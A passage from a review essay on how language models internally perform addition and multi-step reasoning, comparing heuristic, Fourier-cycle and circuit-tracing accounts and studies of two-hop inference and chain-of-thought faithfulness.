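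Llama-3-8B was accurate on all of these patterns when the answer fitted in one token. When Baeumel and colleagues tested it on six-digit numbers, which are split into two tokens each, its accuracy dropped sharply on sums where a carry had to pass through a 9 in the second token to reach the first. They conclude that the model uses the same one-column lookahead. That may be true across tokens, but within a token it handled carries that passed through two columns. Llama-3-8B is the smaller of the two Llama models that Nikankin and colleagues studied, and its heuristics, whatever they are, can together handle such carries.

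Yao Yan, in *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), found more direct signs of carrying in a version of the same model trained to follow instructions. Probes could read column sums and carry indicators from its middle layers, before the answer's digits became readable in deeper ones. This order is consistent with column addition, but a probe can't show that the later layers use the carry.

In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues tested 12 models on numbers of up to about 20 digits, examining only their answers. They checked whether A + B and B + A gave the same answer, whether accuracy changed consistently with length, and whether the models could still add when other symbols replaced the digits (Y for 7, for instance). An earlier version of the study, *Do PhD-level LLMs Truly Grasp Elementary Addition?* (2025), reported accuracy of 73.8% to 99.8% with ordinary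 digits and a drop to 7.5% with the new symbols. Accuracy didn't fall steadily as the numbers got longer, which would be odd if the models were repeating one step for each column.

The symbol test that Yan and colleagues offer as evidence of pattern matching requires translating symbols as well as adding. Even a model that uses column addition must translate Y to 7 before it can use the stored fact that 7 + 5 is 12. It could fail at that translation while its method for adding ordinary digits was intact, much as the small network in *Assign and Add* could add before it could look up every variable. The results count against the claim that the model applies its rules to any symbols it is given, but they don't directly test whether it carries digits.

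Larger models also make errors near the point where a carry begins. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several 2025 models, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to add numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. In most of its mistakes, Claude carried when a column added up to 9 or failed to carry when it added up to 10. GPT-5 and Gemini more often lined up the two numbers wrongly. Both kinds of error look like mistakes in applying column addition. But a network that only estimates each column's total could also make the carrying errors, since 9 and 10 are the totals it would most easily confuse.

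Multiplication errors can also show what a model gets partly right. Bolton and colleagues examined 3,542 wrong tens digits from the small model Qwen3.5-2B and found that 92.7% had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct digit, compared with about 44% expected by chance. A bag of heuristics could produce this pattern if its parity rule were stronger than its other rules, but so could a periodic representation of numbers, which Bolton and colleagues suggest. Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma 4 E2B were at chance, so the pattern isn't general.

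### The same verdict on a board game

In 2024, researchers examining Othello-GPT, the small model trained on lists of Othello moves, also concluded that it probably uses a bag of heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues cite this result alongside their own. An Othello move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's pieces between the new piece and another of the player's pieces. In total, 1,036 arrangements of pieces can make a move legal, and individual neurons in three of the model's eight layers identified about three quarters of them almost perfectly.

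The model also has to determine who owns each piece, and ownership changes during the game. When a player moves to square A4 and the next two squares in the row, B4 and C4, are occupied, one of the model's rules shifts its estimate toward the opponent owning B4, C4 and D4. The shift is sometimes wrong, but later layers usually correct it. The researchers couldn't rule out a single compact algorithm operating alongside these rules.

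A more algorithmic solution may not be possible in a network of this design. Which pieces a move flips depends on who owned them before, and that depends on earlier flips. But a layer can't use the finished board from an earlier move if only a later layer produces it. The model has to reconstruct the position from partly processed information, and many local rules may be a reasonable way to do that.

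These rules are enough for the model to make a legal move almost every time. An Othello board has only 64 squares, so a large enough set of local rules could cover every position. Nikankin and colleagues point out that arithmetic has no such limit and that no heuristic of the kind they found is likely to work for every possible result.

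## Arithmetic: the evidence for a general method, and whether the findings conflict

A few months after Nikankin and colleagues reported a bag of heuristics, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) reached a very different conclusion about nearly the same models in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They concluded that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B (an updated version of Llama3-8B) all add with a form of the clock method found in small networks.

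Kantamneni and Tegmark tested each model on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, where every number and answer is a single token. Llama3.1-8B got 98.0% right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%. They did most of their detailed work on GPT-J because its neurons are easier to interpret, so the model they explain best gets about a fifth of these sums wrong.

### Numbers on a line and four cycles

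They began with the way GPT-J represents a single number. Just after the first layer, the activations for different numbers contain strong repeating patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10. There is also a direction along which the numbers from 0 to 99 lie roughly in order on a line. Kantamneni and Tegmark added a slower cycle of 100 and described each number a by nine values:

a, together with cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

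They call this code a helix, the shape traced by a point that moves along a line while going around a circle. Each cycle is a *Fourier feature*, which encodes a number by its position in a repeating pattern. For example, 36 is at the start of the 2-cycle because it is even, one fifth of the way around the 5-cycle, six tenths of the way around the 10-cycle, and 36 hundredths of the way around the 100-cycle. The short cycles carry exact information about the last digit, while the line and the 100-cycle give the number's rough size.

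The researchers used patching to test whether the network uses this code. They ran GPT-J on a sum with a different first number, such as 21 + 59, and replaced the activation at that number with a reconstruction of the activation for 36 from the nine values. At the best layer, this raised the score of the new answer (here 36 + 59 = 95) by an average of 7.21. The real activation raised it by 8.34, and a reconstruction from the nine directions in which the activations vary most raised it by 6.13. The code also worked for numbers left out of the fitting, but it failed when the researchers shuffled the numbers before fitting.

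This is good evidence that GPT-J uses the code to add, but the code isn't the whole of GPT-J's representation of numbers. The nine general directions did better than the helix when the task was to multiply by 1.5, to divide by 5 and drop the remainder, or to solve x − a = 0.

Even when a network represents numbers along a line, cycles can help it add because they separate neighboring numbers more clearly. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line closely to GPT-J's representations of numbers and tried adding by position along it. For answers below 100, this got fewer than 20% of the sums right, while GPT-J gets more than 80%. On the line, 95 and 96 are so close together that a small error in position changes the answer, but they are 36° apart on the 10-cycle and on opposite sides of the 2-cycle.

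### From two numbers to their sum

Kantamneni and Tegmark number GPT-J's 28 layers from 0 to 27. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the codes for the two numbers to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the code for the sum there, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for the possible answers. Patching just 20 of the 448 attention heads had 84% of the effect of patching them all, and patching 11 of the 28 MLPs had 95% of the effect of patching all 28.

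They then studied individual neurons. With all but about 1% of its neurons fixed at their average values, GPT-J still completed 80% of the test sums. For each neuron in that 1%, they fitted a formula that predicts its input from a, b and a + b, using only the line and the four cycles. When they replaced the real inputs with the predicted ones, GPT-J kept about 75% of its performance.

Kantamneni and Tegmark have strong evidence that the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 receive the codes for a and b and produce the code for a + b, but they couldn't isolate the calculation that gives the clock its name. They suspect that it uses trigonometric identities like those in the small networks. They treat the appearance of the sum on a helix as compelling evidence for the clock in all three models. It seems weaker than that, because a network that stores every number on a helix would store the sum there even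 if it had looked the answer up in a table or used the pizza method. The experiments establish the code and the location of the addition more firmly than they establish the use of trigonometry.

GPT-J's mistakes fit the helical code. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were ten too low and 27.9% were ten too high. Answers ten apart have the same position on the cycles of 2, 5 and 10, so only the linear component and the cycle of 100 can separate them. Failing to carry would also make an answer ten too low, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found that these errors weren't significantly more likely in sums that needed a carry. They think the errors arise when the model converts the helix into an answer.

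### Six months after August

If language models have a general method for adding, they should also use it in questions that don't look like sums, such as which month comes six months after August. Feucht and colleagues used patching experiments to locate the step in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that combines the month with the number of months. They found that the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. Small networks add on a circle, and earlier researchers had found that language models arrange the months in a circle, but the month circle has no visible role in this addition.

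They showed this by patching in both directions, replacing only the small part of the activation that carries the result. When they patched from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, and such patches gave the predicted month about as often as the unpatched model gives the right one. When they patched from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, the model tended to output 14. These patches gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases, if answers exactly 100 too high are also counted.

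The second experiment also separates totals that lead to the same month. Both 3 and 15 correspond to March, yet patches from the two kinds of question made the model output different numbers. Llama-3.1-8B also answered every question correctly when the total was 12 or less, but only 55% of those with a higher total. A network that simply moved around a circle of twelve months could not distinguish 3 from 15, and it would be as accurate on four months after November as on four months after January.

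Feucht and colleagues didn't study how the model converts 14 to February, so that step remains unexplained. They also say they don't understand how the model numbers the days of the week. The patching results made most sense with Monday as 5, while another experiment worked best with Saturday as 0. These agree if only the last digit matters, because counting from Monday as 5 makes Saturday 10.

### Twenty-eight neurons

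To find which neurons do the addition, they searched layer 18 for neurons whose output vectors lie largely within the part of the activation that carries a sum. Using a cutoff chosen by eye, they found 28, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons. These 28 included every neuron that met the same cutoff for months or weekdays, and all but one of those that met it for hours.

The table gives the model's accuracy when it is intact, when every neuron in layer 18's MLP except these 28 is switched off, and when only these 28 are switched off. The rest of the network stays on in all three cases.

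| Task | Intact | Only the 28 in layer 18 | Without the 28 | Chance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sums of numbers from 1 to 100 | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |
| Adding 1 to 24 hours to a time | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Adding 1 to 12 months to a month | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Adding 1 to 7 days to a weekday | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |

The model therefore depends heavily on the same few neurons in all four tasks. Attention heads still have to bring the numbers together and later layers have to produce the answer, so the neurons aren't a complete adding circuit. Something else also contributes, since the model still gets 24% of sums right without these neurons.

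As the sum increases, the activation of each of the 28 neurons rises and falls in a cycle that repeats every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Feucht and colleagues had separately trained probes on ordinary sums to read these six cycles from the model's activations, and each neuron writes along the directions that the probes found for its cycle. Two of the neurons respond to whether the sum is odd or even. Switching off just those two moved some probability from the right answer to the neighboring numbers, which have the wrong parity.

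The researchers also used the probes to change the model's answers to questions about months. For "four months after March", the total is 7. If they set the cycles to 6, the model should answer June instead of July. On average, its answers did follow such changes. But the researchers had to make the cycles ten times stronger than normal, and the method mostly failed on some questions, such as "three months after January". The model may have other information about the total that the altered cycles can't override at normal strength.

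The combining step is easier to see in Llama's neurons than in GPT-J's. Each neuron computes two weighted sums of its input, applies a function to one of them, and then multiplies the two, an operation the clock method needs. For questions about hours, one factor in 17 of the 28 neurons depends mainly on the starting time and the other on the number of hours to add. In one such neuron, the first factor is active when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second when the number of hours leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. This looks like part of a method for adding remainders. For plain sums, however, both factors depend on both numbers in every neuron, and Feucht and colleagues don't derive the trigonometric identities from the weights.

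### Working out 18 + 4

Feucht and colleagues plotted what the neurons contribute when the model is asked what time it will be four hours after 18:00. Each neuron adds a small arrow to the circle for its cycle, and the arrows on each circle add up to a longer one that points toward the answer's position. The answer, 22, leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 2, and a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, 10 or 20. The 10-cycle fixes the last digit, and the 20-cycle also restricts the tens digit to even values. That leaves 2, 22, 42 and so on, which the cycles of 50 and 100 can distinguish between.

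The next table shows how some possible answers would score if all six cycles counted equally. As with the clock, an answer c scores cos(2π(22 − c)/T) on a cycle of length T.

| Possible answer | Cycles of 2, 5, 10 and 20 | Cycles of 50 and 100 | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 22 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 2 or 42 | 4.00 | −0.50 | 3.50 |
| 20 or 24 | 1.31 | 1.96 | 3.27 |
| 12 or 32 | 2.00 | 1.12 | 3.12 |
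| 21 or 23 | 1.07 | 1.99 | 3.06 |
| 122 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |

The fast cycles can't separate 22 from 2 or 42, and the slow ones can hardly separate it from 21 or 23. Together they clearly separate 22 from every other number below 100, but not from 122, because 100 is a multiple of every cycle's length. This would explain why the patched model sometimes gave 114 for six months after August. A line like the one in GPT-J's code would separate 22 from 122.

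In the real network, the neurons for the cycles of 50 and 100 were almost inactive on this question, so the model's later layers must have used some other signal to distinguish 22:00 from 02:00. Feucht and colleagues think their cutoff probably missed some neurons with long cycles, since keeping only the 28 neurons caused errors mostly on sums of two large numbers. They therefore explain the answer's last digit more completely than its size.

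### A rough size and an exact last digit

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar division of labor in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, when it adds 36 and 59. One path works with approximate values, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a total near 92. The other combines a number that ends in 6 with a number that ends in 9 to get a total that ends in 5. Together, the two results give 95.

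A network doesn't need to carry if its estimate of the sum is close enough. If the estimate is 92 and the last digit is 5, the network could choose 95, which is three away, over 85, which is seven away. Because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, an estimate off by more than five would produce an answer off by ten, which is also GPT-J's usual mistake.

The evidence comes from an indirect method, described in the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*. The researchers train a more interpretable replacement for the model's MLPs and trace the steps of the computation through it. The replacement has 30 million *features*, each active on relatively few inputs. Lindsey and colleagues treat the resulting diagrams of the computation as hypotheses and test them by changing the original model's activations. They got satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases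 come from that quarter.

One of these cases is a good test of whether the last-digit path is general. The feature for 6 + 9 was also active in a list of academic references, just before the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. To predict that year, 1995, the model has to add 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The feature was also active in a table of costs that rose by a fixed amount, and in a list of astronomical measurements where the next number was the end time of a 39-minute period that began at minute 6.

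The model can use such results without stating them. When a line of code requires the value of (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 push the model toward answering 9, but they also contribute to the steps that produce 27. Other features, which respond to the type of expression, help determine which effect prevails. Lindsey and colleagues don't know how the model recognizes that a list of references calls for addition.

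When researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it said that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They found that it used the same two paths in that conversation as when it was given only the sum. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, suggests that the model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but has to develop its own way of doing it. A model's explanation of its arithmetic is therefore poor evidence of which method it uses or whether it can add.

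### One mechanism at two levels

Claude's paths, Llama's cycles and Nikankin and colleagues' heuristics have much in common. For example, a neuron with a cycle of 5 might be most active when the answer leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. If its peak activity is 1, it falls to 0.31 for remainders of 1 and 3, and to −0.81 for remainders of 0 and 4. Nikankin and colleagues' program, which classified neurons by their strongest responses, would label this one "remainder 2 when divided by 5". Feucht and colleagues would put it in the group with a period of 5.

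Both descriptions are correct, as they were for a single frequency of the clock. On its own, the neuron is a heuristic that favors one fifth of all answers, but it is also one term in a Fourier sum with neurons that peak at other remainders. Listing the neurons one at a time will therefore turn up a bag of heuristics even though their outputs add up to a method.

The position of the neurons also supports this interpretation. In Llama-3.1-8B, the sum is available just after layer 18. The neuron that Nikankin and colleagues found for results between 150 and 180 is in layer 24 of Llama3-8B, a model of the same size and design. If that model also has the result by then, the neuron may only be helping to turn it into a token. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that neurons in the last nine layers of GPT-J mostly do this, reading the encoded sum and making particular answers more likely. Many of the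 heuristics could then be the last stage of a more general method.

The labels also depend partly on the tools. Anthropic's method favors features that are active on few inputs, and it produced what Lindsey and colleagues call a lookup table for single digits. Their entry for 6 + 9 could be a real entry in a table of 100 digit pairs, or a small piece of a smooth cycle that the method has cut up. Lindsey and colleagues also call the two paths heuristics, although combining the exact last digit with a close enough estimate gives the right answer for every sum.

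### Where the accounts conflict

This reconciliation works best for small numbers. Nikankin and colleagues used numbers up to 300, while Kantamneni and Tegmark stopped at 99, partly because GPT-J's line has a sharp break at 100. Three-digit numbers seem to occupy a different part of its activations. A neuron on the 100-cycle that is active for results from 150 to 180 should also be active from 50 to 80. A neuron active only from 150 to 180 isn't on any of the six cycles, and a network may need many such neurons to cover the larger numbers. The models could have an orderly method for two-digit sums and a more piecemeal one for larger sums.

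The meaning of the errors is also disputed. GPT-J fails on a fifth of two-digit sums, which seems to count against an algorithm. Defenders of the clock could reply that the network carries out a sound method imprecisely, and that an imprecise reading of the helix would produce the mistakes of exactly ten. But a bag of heuristics with good rules for last digits and weak rules for size would make the same mistakes. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the calculation that would decide between these explanations. Their formulas also leave about a quarter of the performance unexplained, and heuristics outside the code might account for some of it.

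Llama3.1-8B also complicated their account, because it was the best of their models at addition but gave the weakest evidence for a helix at the final position. They suggested that its neurons, which multiply two factors, might allow additional methods, and noted that some of the neurons Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama3-8B were unlike any they had seen in GPT-J. Feucht and colleagues later found cycles in Llama that clearly affect its answers, which largely resolves this doubt, though their work doesn't show that the model uses only those cycles.

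Newer models may depend on cycles much less. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) compared Llama3.1-8B with Google's Gemma4-12B-it. In each model, they identified the part of the activation that controls the answer and patched only the 11 directions in it that best matched Fourier features. This had 84% of the full effect in Llama but only 23% in Gemma. Their main experiments on Gemma used layer 43 of 48, where the model is about to write the first digit, so its earlier layers may still add with cycles. Even so, the gap between the two models means that cycles can't yet be a general account of how language models add.

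For two-digit sums in Llama-3.1-8B, the findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Individually, the neurons are heuristics, and their combined output behaves much like an algorithm with some imprecision. For larger numbers and other models, the disagreement is factual. One way to settle it would be to check whether the outputs of all the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues labeled with a given remainder add up to the right position for every pair of numbers up to 300. They should if the model uses a general method, but if it uses a loose collection of rules, some pairs should fail.

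### Shared causes and a limited range

The mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B, whatever it is called, is a shared cause of the model's answers to sums and to questions about months. Switching off neurons chosen for their role in sums reduced accuracy on months from 81% to 37%, which would not have happened if the model had memorized its answers about months separately. There is similar evidence for the 6 + 9 feature in Claude, because changing it altered a date in a list of references in the way expected from addition.

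Juan and colleagues provide a less clear case. They gave Gemma sums and subtractions both as text and as pictures of text. When they took directions that controlled the answer to one operation and reused them for the other in the same format, the directions had on average 77% of their normal effect. Directions reused between text and pictures for the same operation had only 53% of the normal effect, but this rose to 91% after the researchers rotated and rescaled them to match. The model evidently arranges numbers the same way in each case. But Davies requires a single component that helps produce all the answers, and two copies of the same arrangement in different places wouldn't meet that requirement.

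The 28 neurons are used for several subjects and also matter when the questions are reworded, but Llama-3.1-8B answers some of the reworded questions poorly. When Feucht and colleagues asked in which month a pregnant woman would give birth, the model got 19% right, compared with 81% for the plain question about months. Switching off the 28 neurons reduced the 19% to 13%. The model also did poorly when asked directly for the remainder of a sum after division by 12, even though questions about months require an equivalent step. A shared mechanism for addition therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will use it on every question that needs it, or that it will convert the total correctly.

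The size of the numbers is the more serious limit. The experiments with sums covered numbers up to about 100, and the cycles alone can't distinguish totals that are 100 apart. The experiments also mostly concern answers that fit in a single token. Gemma writes one digit at a time, and Juan and colleagues found that it has usually worked out the second digit of a two-digit answer before it writes the first. They could redirect the second digit in 77.6% of cases by changing a part of the activation that barely affects the first. The answers they tested went no higher than 99, so the model never had to pass a carry through several columns. Baeumel and colleagues found that older models go wrong on such carries.

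## Logic and multi-step inference: what has been found inside

In Llama-3.1-8B, a single MLP performs most of the computation for adding two small numbers. Many reasoning problems instead require the model to work out one result and then use it to get another. The method also has to work regardless of what the problem is about. For example, if Amy is in front of Bob and Bob is in front of Carl, then Amy is in front of Carl, whoever they are.

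### A pattern that works for any words

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for a method of this kind in Llama3-70B. They gave it lines of three words in which the last word repeats either the first (the pattern ABA) or the second (ABB). After two complete lines, such as "cat sun cat" and "lamp tree lamp", the model had to finish a third, such as "door fish", where the right answer is "door". They picked the words at random so that associations between particular words couldn't help, and the model still got 95% right.

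The paper found three groups of attention heads that perform most of this computation. In the early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* compare the last word of each complete line with the two before it and mark it as an A or a B. In the middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* collect these marks at the end of the prompt and predict that an A comes next. In the late layers, *retrieval heads* find the word in the A position of the unfinished line and copy it to the output.

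A patching experiment tested whether the early heads pass on the word or its role. Compare these two prompts:

- cat sun cat, lamp tree lamp, door fish (ABA)
- sun cat cat, tree lamp lamp, fish door (ABB)

The complete lines end in the same words, "cat" and "lamp", and the right answer to both prompts is "door". If the heads pass on only the word, copying their output from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt should change nothing. If they pass on its role, the model should apply ABB to "door fish" and answer "fish", which is wrong for both original prompts. Copying the output of a fairly small number of heads moved the scores toward "fish". When Yang and colleagues switched off the most important heads in any of the three groups, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. To get the same effect with the least important heads in the same layers, they had to switch off nearly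 all of them.

Llama3-70B therefore uses the same components for words it is unlikely to have seen together, which is the kind of shared cause Davies required. The evidence covers only two patterns, though, and the patching used 20 prompts that the model answered correctly. The early and middle heads' outputs also kept some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues think this might help explain why models reason better about some subjects than others.

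A model can also learn such patterns by a shortcut. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on a version of the task with one complete line. To test for an abstract role, they subtracted the average activation for one role, added the average for the other, and counted how often the network switched to the answer that the other pattern requires. Networks trained on only 100 different words and two patterns could solve new problems, but their answers switched only 5% of the time. With ten patterns, the rate was 95%. Much longer training on few words also raised the rate sharply, and this delayed rise resembles grokking.

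In another experiment, some words appeared only as A and the others only as B during training. A network could then recognize the pattern from the type of word at the end of the line, without comparing any words. These networks got nearly everything right on new problems of the same kind, but changing the role almost never switched their answers. When Li and Webb reversed the roles of the words, the networks with a small vocabulary failed and those with a larger one passed. Passing doesn't prove that they compared the words, because a network could also pass by copying whichever word in the unfinished line was of the same type as the last word of the complete line.

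The small networks reproduced only the symbol abstraction heads and applied the pattern to new words by a different mechanism. Even networks without attention responded to the change of role, so the variety of the training data seems to matter more than the networks' design.

### Working out a truth value

Logic problems require a model to combine facts as well as recognize a pattern. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on problems that covered eleven rules of logic, used random letters and took one or two steps. One example is "A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is", where ¬ means "not" and the answer is True. The models had to answer immediately, without written reasoning.

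The researchers went layer by layer, replacing the activations for one part of the problem at a time with an average. Replacing those for the facts did the most damage in the early layers, those for the logical expression in the middle layers, and those for the question in the late layers. The order was the same when the expression came before the facts, so it doesn't simply follow the order of the text.

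They also changed one fact so that the answer flipped (in the example, changing B to True makes C False), then patched in activations from the original problem to see which ones restored the original answer. The most effective were at the value of the changed fact in early layers, at the end of the expression in middle layers and at the end of the question in late layers. On harder problems, the late layers also tended to depend more on the original facts.

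Some attention heads, mostly in the middle and late layers, attend to earlier occurrences of the words "True" and "False". When Chen and colleagues ablated 64 of these heads in Qwen3-14B, the right answer's lead in probability over the wrong one fell by 0.74 (a model that is certain and correct has a lead of 1). Ablating 64 heads with no identified role made almost no difference. The roles were less distinct in the other two model families. In Mistral, removing heads with no identified role was also harmful, and in Llama, removing any of the three identified types of head had much the same effect.

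This is good evidence of how the models bring the facts together, at least in Qwen3, but it doesn't explain how they work out the value of "¬A or ¬B". Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what the MLPs compute. Qwen3-14B's scores give reason to doubt that it applies "not", "and" and "or" by one general procedure. When the facts came first, it solved 100% of the problems based on De Morgan's laws, such as the example above, but only 54.1% of those based on contradictions, such as "A and ¬A". If it used a general procedure, it should do at least as well on the contradictions.

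The mechanism for moving facts around is the same across letters, rules and prompt orders. The researchers didn't test longer chains or everyday language, and they analyzed only problems that a model got right both before and after the fact changed. When the facts came first in the prompt, the Qwen3 models got both versions right on about 75% of the problems, Llama on 38% and Mistral on 35%. Random guessing would get both right 25% of the time, so some of Llama's and Mistral's successes were probably luck.

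### Two known facts and no conclusion

A model can learn two facts and still fail to combine them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this failure in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* by training an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities. For example, if two of the facts are that Ada's employer is Borealis and that Borealis's city is Oslo, then the answer to the two-step question "Ada, employer, city" is "Oslo".

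The model learned 40,000 facts individually and also trained on 273,600 two-step questions. The researchers left 2,000 of the facts out of these training questions. The table shows the model's accuracy on new two-step questions, grouped by whether each fact had appeared in a two-step question during training.

| Employer fact | City fact | Accuracy |
|---|---|---:|
| Practiced | Practiced | 100% |
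| Not practiced | Practiced | Over 80% |
| Practiced | Not practiced | Almost 0% |
| Not practiced | Not practiced | Almost 0% |

The model had learned some facts that it had never used in a chain of inference. It could usually use such a fact as the first step of a chain, but it couldn't use one as the last step.

To find out why, Zhang and colleagues converted activations at each layer into scores for possible words. The next table applies their findings to the example, assuming the model hadn't practiced the city fact.

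| Layers | "Borealis, city" | "Ada, employer, city" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Combine Borealis with "city" to get Oslo | Combine Ada with "employer" to get Borealis |
| 6 to 8 | Turn Oslo into the output word | Need to combine Borealis with "city", but never learned to |

The model stores the fact that Borealis is in Oslo in its early layers. In the two-step question about Ada, the model identifies Borealis as Ada's employer only around layer 5, and a forward pass can't go back to an earlier layer. The later layers therefore have to retrieve Oslo, but training on the single-fact question only trained them to turn Oslo into a word. If training had included the same two-step question about Carl, who also works for Borealis, the later layers would have had to learn that Borealis is in Oslo, and the model could then have answered the question about Ada as well.

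Several experiments support this explanation. Late in training, the model usually still gave the right answer to a two-step question when the researchers replaced the activation for Borealis with one from a different fact that also led to Borealis. When they blocked layers 6 to 8 from passing information from "employer" to "city", accuracy on two-step questions fell to almost zero. Blocking the same layers from passing information from "Borealis" to "city" made little difference to the single-fact question.

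They also trained a version whose lower and upper halves had the same weights, so the upper half could use any fact stored in the lower half. It got 97% right when the city fact was the only one it hadn't practiced, and 84% when it had practiced neither fact. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because this version had no extra two-step questions to learn from. Accuracy with neither fact practiced was between 54% and 66% with a different type of transformer, or with natural-language questions built from a database of real facts.

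The original network has a mechanism that works for every Borealis employee, so it hasn't just memorized complete chains. But it needs to learn twice that Borealis is in Oslo, once to answer direct questions and again to use the fact at the end of a chain. In Evans's terms, the network has two separate entries for one fact, and training on direct questions fills in only one of them.

### Right answers without the middle step

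Pretrained language models have many more layers and learn from less orderly text, so they may not fail for the same reason. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveys work on such models. Biran and colleagues (2024) found that many two-step failures occurred because the model computed the intermediate answer in too late a layer. They corrected some of these failures by copying the activation from a later layer back into an earlier one and rerunning the rest of the network. This agrees well with the explanation from the eight-layer network.

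Other results in the survey count against the idea that pretrained models usually chain facts. If many web pages mention both Ada and Oslo, a model can associate them without working out that Ada works for Borealis. Ju and colleagues (2024) found neurons that directly link the start of a chain to its final answer. Sohee Yang and colleagues (2025) found that models formed an internal representation of the intermediate entity when they chained facts, but not when they took a shortcut. When the researchers excluded shortcuts, performance fell by roughly two thirds.

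Lin and colleagues (2025) found that models used a different shortcut when solving multi-step arithmetic problems without writing out the steps. The models often ignored the order of the operations, as if 5 − 2 were the same as 2 − 5. This worked on problems that followed a fixed template, but performance collapsed when the premises were in shuffled order. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that irrelevant facts in the prompt led pretrained models to guess a plausible answer, although further training could teach them to look up the intermediate entity instead.

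The drop to a third is the most damaging of these results because it concerns ordinary factual questions that people might use to show that a model can reason. It means an evaluator can't assume that a correct answer to a two-step question came from two steps. Models may still sometimes chain facts, since the intermediate entity was present for the answers that survived.

### Does holding both premises count as the ability?

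If a person knows that Ada works for Borealis and knows where Borealis is, but doesn't answer when asked which city Ada's employer is in, we would probably say that she could have worked it out. She would answer if given a reminder or a little more time, and she could combine any other pair of facts she knew in the same way.

The eight-layer network, by contrast, recalls both facts reliably, and it can chain facts if it has practiced the last one in a chain. But if it has only learned a fact individually, layers 6 to 8 never learned that fact, so better conditions within a single forward pass wouldn't let them use it as the last step. The wrong answer isn't a performance error, because nothing interfered with a working mechanism. The network has the competence to recall each fact, but in one pass it lacks a general competence to draw conclusions from the facts it knows.

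The pretrained models in Biran and colleagues' cases are closer to the person who needs a reminder. They had the required facts in a usable form, and some gave the right answer once the intermediate result was available early enough. But a late intermediate result still counts against the claim that a model can chain facts in one unassisted pass, because getting that result in time is part of the task.

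Suppose a simple program queries the eight-layer network for Ada's employer, takes the answer "Borealis", and then queries it for Borealis's city. The network would return "Oslo", because it can answer both questions separately. Its weights haven't changed, but the network and the program together can chain any two facts that the network can retrieve. Anyone who claims that "the model" can or can't do two-step inference therefore has to specify whether they mean the network alone or the network with the program.

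### Competence in the written process

A model that writes a chain of thought can do what the program does. If it writes "Ada works for Borealis", later forward passes can use "Borealis" from the first layer onward. The problem that the eight-layer network could not solve then becomes two direct questions. The procedure is partly in the written text, which stores the intermediate results, and partly in whatever the network uses to choose the next step. Anyone evaluating this system needs to know whether it chooses suitable steps across a wide range of problems and uses what it has already written.

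Pan and colleagues describe evidence that models can use their own text. Cabannes and colleagues (2024) found "iteration heads", which attend to the previous written step while the model produces the next one. But the text doesn't always contain the procedure. Pfau and colleagues (2024) replaced the written steps with rows of dots, and models still solved some complex problems. The dots carry no intermediate results, so the extra forward passes must have helped through the activations.

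Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether a model's written steps affect its answer. They took problems that the model had answered correctly and changed one step to include an error, such as a 7 in place of a 2. They then deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. The table shows their results for Google's Gemma-2-9B.

| Type of problem | Accuracy before any change | Wrong answers after an inserted error |
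|---|---:|---:|
| School math (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

On the easy math problems, Gemma nearly always reached the right answer despite the error, usually without mentioning it. Changing numbers in harder arithmetic problems led to wrong answers 64.5% of the time, so the kind of error doesn't explain the difference between the tests. Jia and Mu conclude that written steps mostly don't affect the answer on easy problems but do on hard ones. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same tendency.

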